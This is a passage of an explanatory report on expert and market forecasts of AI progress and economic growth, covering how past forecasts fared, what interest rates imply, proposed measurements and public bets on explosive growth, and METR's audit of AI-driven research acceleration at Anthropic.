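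The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports growth forecasts from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and sees a one-in-ten chance that they will grow by 10% or more. The median forecast for emerging and developing economies is close to 6%, compared with actual growth of 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off developing economies' usual route out of low-productivity work.

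In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median forecast for US growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. LEAP's 5% combines economists' forecasts with those of the other experts and covers all advanced economies, so it doesn't show that economists have raised their growth forecasts. Across the first three LEAP surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four fields, and these were rarely statistically significant.

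### How the early forecasts turned out

In late 2025, panel members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Because the best score counts, the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or more even if later problem sets are harder.

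The miss is real but less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader noted in a comment on the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each, three in total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Counting the best score on any set also makes high results more likely, since a model needs to do well only once.

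The forecasts of the 80% time horizon also look too low. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median forecast of three hours for the end of the year, and within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

To grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is the long-run trend since 2019. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.5 hours. The experts' forecast for eight hours implies a much sharper slowdown, because growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2030 would mean doubling only once every two and a half years or more. These are medians from two separate questions, so few individuals may hold both views, but the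 two forecasts together are hard to reconcile with any measured trend.

METR's November readings may have exceeded both forecasts. GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a horizon of a working week. If that is its 50% horizon, and the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons applies, its 80% horizon is between about seven and ten hours. However, the report is second-hand, and the question doesn't resolve until the end of December.

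In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of math problems that might take a PhD student days. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the harder fourth tier. The two figures are for different problems, but the forecast was almost certainly far too cautious.

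### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also checked the forecasts on 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. The table, from its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
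| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but these are not independent tests, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them.

Both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines removed 10,000.

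The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This probably partly explains why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

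### Were other forecasts too slow as well?

The AI Impacts survey asks large numbers of AI researchers when they expect various milestones, and their forecasts became much earlier between 2022 and 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. None of these forecasts can be checked yet. The changes may mean that researchers came to regard the earlier forecasts as too late, but this is uncertain because different wordings of the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, and the two surveys didn't have the same respondents.

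Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and update them at any time, have moved even further. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about five. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. LEAP's 2050 date is much later partly because its definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus users forecast when AI will pass a list of specific tests.

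Metaculus also has a longer record of checkable AI forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Their deadlines ranged from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, only 69 had a clear answer.

*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated very roughly that progress on quantitative measures had been 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The project was grading its own work, but it had little reason to report that its predictions were too fast.

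Over the same period, LEAP's median expert underestimated AI progress, while *AI 2027* overestimated it. Forecasters can't rely on averaging the two forecasts, though, because future errors may differ in size or direction.

### What interest rates imply

Surveys cost respondents nothing if they are wrong, whereas investors lose money. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that if investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders have to offer savers more. In the standard model:

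real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

Here θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With that θ and 1% for impatience, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. An expected risk of extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future that may not come. High rates would therefore suggest that investors expect transformative AI, but wouldn't show whether they expect it to go well.

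As evidence, Chow and colleagues show that real interest rates have tended to be higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. When they first published the argument in January 2023, they concluded that long-term rates were too low for markets to expect transformative AI within 30 years.

Low interest rates can rule out that investors are confident of explosive growth, but not that they see a moderate chance of it. Suppose a bond pays out in 30 years. If growth explodes well before then, people will be so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. A 25% chance of this lowers the bond's price today by about 25%, which raises its annual yield by only about one percentage point. With θ equal to 1, the yield rises by −ln(1 − p) / 30, where p is the chance of explosive growth.

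| Chance of explosive growth well before the bond matures | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.1 points |
| 25% | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

The first two rows use the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts gave for growth above 15% before 2100. The interest rates those two views imply for a 30-year bond would differ by less than one percentage point, and government borrowing, aging populations or central banks can easily move rates by that much.

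In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In their model, yields should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth. But yields could also have fallen because the releases disappointed investors who had expected more.

Another objection is that the model assumes everyone gets richer together. If workers expect AI to lower their wages, they may save more, which pushes interest rates down even if total output is about to grow rapidly. Investors may also be wrong. Someone who expects explosive growth can profit by borrowing now at a low fixed rate, but may have to wait many years to do so. Few people who hold this view control enough money to move the bond market.

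### Are good benchmark forecasters good at forecasting GDP?

No one knows yet how accurate the panels' economic forecasts are. The resolved questions from the 2022 tournament concern bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress. Questions about the labor force in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services don't resolve until 2030.

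The closest evidence comes from FRI, which found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Short-term accuracy may likewise not favor either side of the dispute about growth.

The climate results also suggest caution about forecasts of AI's economic effects. Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated how cheaply and widely industry would deploy hydrogen and carbon capture. Economic growth from AI depends on both capability and deployment, so a forecaster could predict capability accurately and still be badly wrong about GDP. However, two climate questions are far too few to show a general pattern.

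Ajeya Cotra's record of forecasting AI gives her views some weight. According to Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, she finished third among forecasters who predicted AI capabilities over 2025. She expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any computer-based task by the early 2030s, and thinks the world of 2050 may be as different from today's as today's is from that of hunter-gatherers. Her record supports the first prediction more than the second, which also depends on robots, factories and what people choose to buy. Cotra values LEAP because its members explain their views and can later see who was right.

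It also takes years of GDP data to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose one person expects average growth of 2.5% and another expects 3.5%, and growth in a typical year is 1.5 points above or below its average. It would take about nine years of data to tell with reasonable confidence which forecast was better. A forecast of 20% growth could be judged much sooner.

### How a median can hide two camps

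A panel's median is the middle panelist's answer, and sometimes hardly anyone else agrees with it. Here are two imaginary panels that forecast growth.

| | Forecasts of the nine members | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 3%, 4%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 6%, 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Panel B | 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 5% | 11% |

Both panels have a median forecast of 5% growth, but in Panel B, four members expect little change and four expect growth of 15% or more. If someone who expects 20% replaced Panel B's middle member, its median would jump to 15%. The same replacement in Panel A would leave its median at 5%. A news report that gave only the medians would make the panels seem equally confident of 5% growth.

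LEAP's experts often disagree widely. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, but a quarter gave it more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%. The experts don't necessarily form two clusters, since a smooth spread of opinion could produce the same quartiles.

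Across all questions where members could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues attribute only about 16% of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to disagreement. The methods differ, but the contrast suggests that experts agree more about GDP than about many of the things AI might do, perhaps because past growth gives everyone the same starting point.

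A panel's median can be reliable even when its members disagree widely. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Weitz, 2026) compared GDP forecasts by companies' chief financial officers with those by professional forecasters. The financial officers disagreed among themselves three times as much as the professionals did, but their consensus was as accurate because their errors canceled out. Errors cancel this way when people make them independently. If half of a panel shares a mistaken assumption about AI, adding more people who share it won't cancel the resulting error.

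Researchers can also average the probabilities, which gives a minority with extreme views more influence. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* prefers the median, mainly for the convenience of getting the same curve whether researchers combine the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability, but expresses uncertainty about which method is best. If five people put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 5%, 5%, 10%, 60% and 70%, the median is 10% and the average is 30%, both far below the two highest answers.

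## Which measurements and bets have been proposed to settle the dispute?

A panel's forecasts can show who was right only after someone measures what happened, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what to measure. A useful common yardstick would pass four tests:

- The two sides predict different values for it.
- New readings arrive within a few years.
- It is hard to game, so nobody can easily improve the figure without improving whatever lies behind it.
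- Someone outside the AI companies can check it.

Familiar measures do little to settle the dispute because the different sides expect similar results. Anyone can look up US GDP growth, but in the survey by Karger and colleagues, every group's median forecast until 2030 was about 2.5%, so growth at that rate wouldn't favor any of them. Benchmark scores arrive quickly, but the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps both think AI could soon saturate most existing benchmarks.

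### Corn yields and transistor density

Cunningham's favorite measure is the growth of cost-efficiency in many industries. Corn yields, transistor density and the efficiency of data compression have all improved steadily for decades, and he expects such measures to improve faster once AI becomes useful. He prefers them because they are unambiguous, matter to the economy and should change before employment does.

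Faster growth in many industries at once would favor those who expect fast growth, while a continuation of the old trends would favor the skeptics. A speed-up in chips and algorithms but not in corn would fit the view of economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias) that AI is making large gains in mathematics and coding but little headway in most other jobs.

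J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond have already collected data on 53 technologies, though only up to 2013. Tracking so many makes a change in the rate of improvement much easier to detect. Suppose each measure improves by 5% a year on average, with random swings of about 10 percentage points, and AI raises the average to 10%. Someone following only corn would need about 16 years of harvests to be reasonably sure of the change, while someone averaging 53 unrelated measures could detect it in one year. A recession or an energy crisis affects many industries together, so the advantage would be smaller in practice, but a broad average would still reveal the change much sooner than any one industry.

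The main difficulty is that these measures don't account for the research effort behind each improvement. If AI took over some of that work, chips might keep improving at the old rate with fewer researchers, and the change wouldn't show up in transistor density. Density could also rise faster because the AI boom has brought more money into chipmaking. Dividing the improvement by the research effort would help with both problems. According to research quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, that ratio has been halving about every 13 years, so it would be notable if it merely stopped falling.

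### What public statistics could show

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that AI was about to make growth accelerate sharply. Cunningham highlights two of these signs, a rising growth rate and a rising share of income going to capital. Nordhaus found little evidence of either, but his paper came out almost two years before ChatGPT.

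Capital's share of income matters because the owners of machines earn the income from work that machines do. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 workers and machines that can do the work of 300 people, workers still receive about three-quarters of income when half of the tasks are automated, and their wages have more than doubled. At 75% automation, they receive only a quarter. Capital's share therefore starts to rise while wages are still growing, so a rising capital share is an earlier warning than falling wages.

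The two sides also predict different values for labor's share of income, which falls sharply in Anthropic's extreme scenario but changes little in Acemoglu's forecast because AI affects too little of the economy. But the share can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising rents or weaker competition, and it responds to AI only after firms have adopted the technology.

AI Frontiers proposes using public data to test three assumptions behind the growth forecasts. One concerns whether AI will master hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. If copywriters' wages fell while nurses, teachers and tradespeople remained valuable, that would support Acemoglu. If wage gaps between occupations shrank faster than retraining could explain as AI spread, that would support Korinek.

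This test doesn't separate the sides well. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, wages for cognitive work also fall while other wages rise. Falling pay for copywriters and rising pay for electricians could therefore be a sign of either modest automation or the fastest automation in Anthropic's model.

Optimists and skeptics also make different assumptions about whether laws, licensing and liability will keep firms from using what AI can do. Faster adoption in health care and other regulated industries would support the optimists, and a plateau would support the skeptics. Adoption surveys come out often enough to be useful if they distinguish hospitals that use AI for office work from those that use it to read scans.

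The last assumption is about whether AI can automate innovation. AI Frontiers suggests tracking patents per research dollar, the time from the start of a project to its first patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. The strongest sign would be research output that grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers. Patent measures are easy to game because AI makes applications easier to write, whether or not the inventions are any good. The success rate of clinical trials is much more difficult to manipulate but takes years to measure.

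In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the skeptics were "winning on points" because wage gaps weren't narrowing, fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors used AI, and scientific productivity wasn't rising. But these figures are weak evidence against explosive growth in the 2030s, because most people who expect such growth didn't predict that the figures would change by early 2026.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a test using programming, the occupation where AI helps most. If AI had greatly improved programmers' productivity, he expects that the total wages paid to programmers would have risen noticeably, and he sees no such rise. But the prediction depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI halves the price of software. If customers buy three times as much, total spending rises by half. If they buy only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter,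 and some of what remains goes to AI companies instead of programmers.

OECD, IMF and European Central Bank forecasts already use one measure from AI research, exposure ratings, to estimate how much of the economy AI could affect. These ratings don't rise when a time horizon doubles, so the forecasts don't reflect most of the progress that METR and Epoch AI record. Anthropic's scenarios vary with AI's capabilities. Financial Express reported that Jack Clark presented them at the IMF and World Bank meetings, but that doesn't mean official economists use them.

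### What AI companies could report

Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, wants AI companies to publish more figures from their own work, because the first signs of AI speeding up AI research should appear there. Mogensen and Stockton describe her proposals.

Companies usually announce benchmark scores when they release a model, so the public can't tell how advanced their unreleased models are. Cotra suggests that they publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Including unreleased models can change estimates of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a 1.7-fold acceleration, while METR found 1.9-fold because it included newer, unreleased models. Internal scores would help settle disagreements about AI capability, but not about how much AI will add to economic growth.

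Cotra also wants to know what share of code changes are both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. This bears more directly on the economic dispute, because if the share approached 100% and the code remained reliable, human review would no longer be the bottleneck. But a company can also raise the share by checking less, so the figure is useful only alongside a count of the defects that reach users.

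Third, she proposes more randomized trials, including some in which companies test their own new tools. A company could give a new model to half of its teams a month before the rest. Nobody would have to give up the old model, so the company could avoid the refusals that weakened METR's follow-up trial. The trial would measure how much the new model adds, but not the total effect of AI.

A summary of her interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, lists three feedback loops to watch. In the narrowest, AI automates AI software research. The next adds the design and manufacture of chips, and the widest adds the rest of the physical supply chain, down to raw materials. The software loop alone is compatible with the 4% to 5% growth that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline, but a supply chain that needed almost no people would be much harder to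 reconcile with it. By the time such a supply chain existed, however, the dispute would be nearly over. The summary also warns that even gains in AI companies' productivity may become visible too late.

### Bets on explosive growth

A bet requires both sides to agree on a statistic, a deadline and a rule for deciding who wins. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that five people agreed to in August 2026. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill win if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Andrew Ho and the economist Benjamin Moll win if it doesn't.

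The rise is measured from the previous peak. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18%, but the fast-growth side would win only if output per person reached 115. The bet uses figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and counts only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

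The fast-growth side staked $60,000 and the other side $240,000, so each dollar can win four. If p is the chance of fast growth, the bet is fair when:

p × 4 = (1 − p) × 1

This gives p = 20%, which isn't necessarily anyone's forecast. If the bettors care only about the expected payment, MacAskill's side must think the chance is higher than that and Moll's side must think it is lower.

The figure changes if a dollar is worth more or less to the bettors after fast growth. The stakes are adjusted for inflation, but people who have become much richer still get less out of an extra dollar. If v is the value of a dollar to them after fast growth divided by its value otherwise, the bet is fair when p = 1 / (1 + 4v).

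| Value of a dollar after fast growth (v) | Chance of fast growth at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 11% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 50% |

If everyone involved thinks a dollar would be worth half as much under fast growth, someone who gives fast growth a 30% chance should bet against it, even though the simple calculation puts the dividing line at 20%. The first row could apply to someone who expects AI to take their job.

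MacAskill's case is different because his $40,000 would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. If he thinks such charities can do much less good after explosive growth, the winnings are worth less to him. There is also no escrow, so the winners have to trust the losers to pay. If the people betting on fast growth thought there was a 10% chance that Moll and Ho wouldn't pay, they would need to put the chance of fast growth at about 22% to break even.

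The bet's result could also mislead across a wide range of outcomes. If GDP per person grew by 10% a year from 2028 to 2033, it would end up 77% larger, far above Moll and Imas's baseline, but Moll would still win. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario, where total GDP growth reaches 15% in 2030, might not be enough for Moll to lose that year, because growth per person is lower than total growth when the population is rising.

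Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but regards the disagreement as genuine. By November, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Hanson had joined Moll's. According to the same report, which is based on a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, Moll could lose $80,000 or win $20,000, double the August amounts at the same odds.

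Some older bets have later deadlines. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, and reports that the economist Bryan Caplan then made a similar bet with Barnett. Caplan describes another bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky expects dramatic change but doesn't know whether it will be good or bad.

| Fast-change side against skeptic | What the fast-change side needs | Deadline | Stakes | Fair at |
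|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person 15% above its earlier peak within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 against $240,000 | 20% |
| Barnett against Sanders | World output or energy use 30% above its previous yearly peak | January 1, 2043 | $1,000 against $4,000, in an index fund | 20% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | At least one of several dramatic changes, in Caplan's judgment | End of 2044 | $1,000 against $5,000 | 17% |

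Barnett and Sanders set their stakes in shares of a stock index fund, so neither loses the return the money could have earned over 20 years. Their energy condition also gives Barnett a way to win if GDP doesn't count much of what AI produces. Karnofsky's bet relies on Caplan to judge the result, so outsiders would find the outcome harder to check.

Some proposed bets are too loose to test much. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes an offer by the writer Freddie deBoer to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that the economy would stay "normal" until February 2029. One of the conditions listed by Mantic allows GDP to be up to 35% higher than in February 2026, which would mean extraordinary growth of about 10.5% a year. But deBoer would lose if any condition failed, and others limit unemployment and job losses in each type of occupation. Users of a play-money market put the chance that all the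 conditions would be met at 60%.

Real-money markets may not distinguish fast growth from explosive growth. Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2033* offers a contract on official growth in that year, but the example ranges in Robinhood's *US real GDP growth in 2029* stop at "6.1% or above". A contract with that top range would pay the same for 7% growth as for 30%. People who expect explosive growth can also buy options that pay off if the stock market rises sharply, which some people worried about AI safety recommend, according to Yglesias (2026) in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. These options are easier to trade than a private bet, but stock prices can rise sharply without fast economic growth.

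Nearly all these bets depend on GDP, so they can settle disputes about GDP, but GDP may be a poor guide to how much AI changes people's lives. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that richer countries and later periods usually have higher GDP, but argues that GDP is only weakly related to prosperity across the different futures that technology could bring.

### How the proposals do on the four tests

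The table applies the tests to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Do the sides predict different values? | Do readings arrive soon? | Is it hard to game? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-efficiency in many industries | Yes, if AI speeds up innovation broadly | Within a few years | Yes, if researchers choose the industries in advance | Yes |
| Growth rate and capital's share | Yes, but mostly later in the decade | No | Yes | Yes |
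| Wages by occupation | Not clearly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI use in regulated industries | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Patents and clinical trials | Yes | Patents sooner than trials | Trials yes, patents no | Yes |
| Best internal benchmark scores | About AI, but not necessarily about growth | Every three months | Partly | Only with company access |
| Share of code that AI writes and reviews | Partly | Yes | Not without data on defects | Only with company access |
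| Randomized trials at AI companies | Partly | Within months | Mostly | Only with company access |
| The 15% bet | Yes, for growth around 15% | By early 2034 | Yes | Yes |

Cost-efficiency probably comes closest to passing all four tests, but its data need updating. The measures from AI companies could give earlier answers if outsiders could verify them.

### Who could audit the companies' figures?

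METR's audit of Anthropic is an early attempt to settle the dispute. According to Infobae, the audit ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It treated informal polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times as fast as very weak evidence.

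Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public from METR's report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's auditors say the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They also say that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another auditor might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

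Even with these limits, the audit revealed details that Anthropic's own publications had obscured. In August, the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher overall effect plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

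METR isn't completely independent of the companies it audits. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Because METR needs a company's permission to audit it again, it has some reason to stay on good terms with that company.

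Mogensen and Stockton describe two alternatives that Cotra considered. Companies could send their figures to an organization that publishes only an industry average, but there are so few leading companies that people could guess which figures were whose. Or a government agency could collect the data in confidence, as central banks do from financial institutions. Cotra doubts that a small agency with few technical staff could interpret the evidence quickly or persuade others to act on it. She compares this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments would have found it much harder to act if no one else had seen the data.

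Companies may be able to publish some useful figures. McCandlish's objection applies mainly to evidence about what is driving the acceleration. Publishing the share of code that AI writes and reviews would reveal little about how to train a better model, so a company could do so every quarter and let an auditor check the calculation against confidential records.
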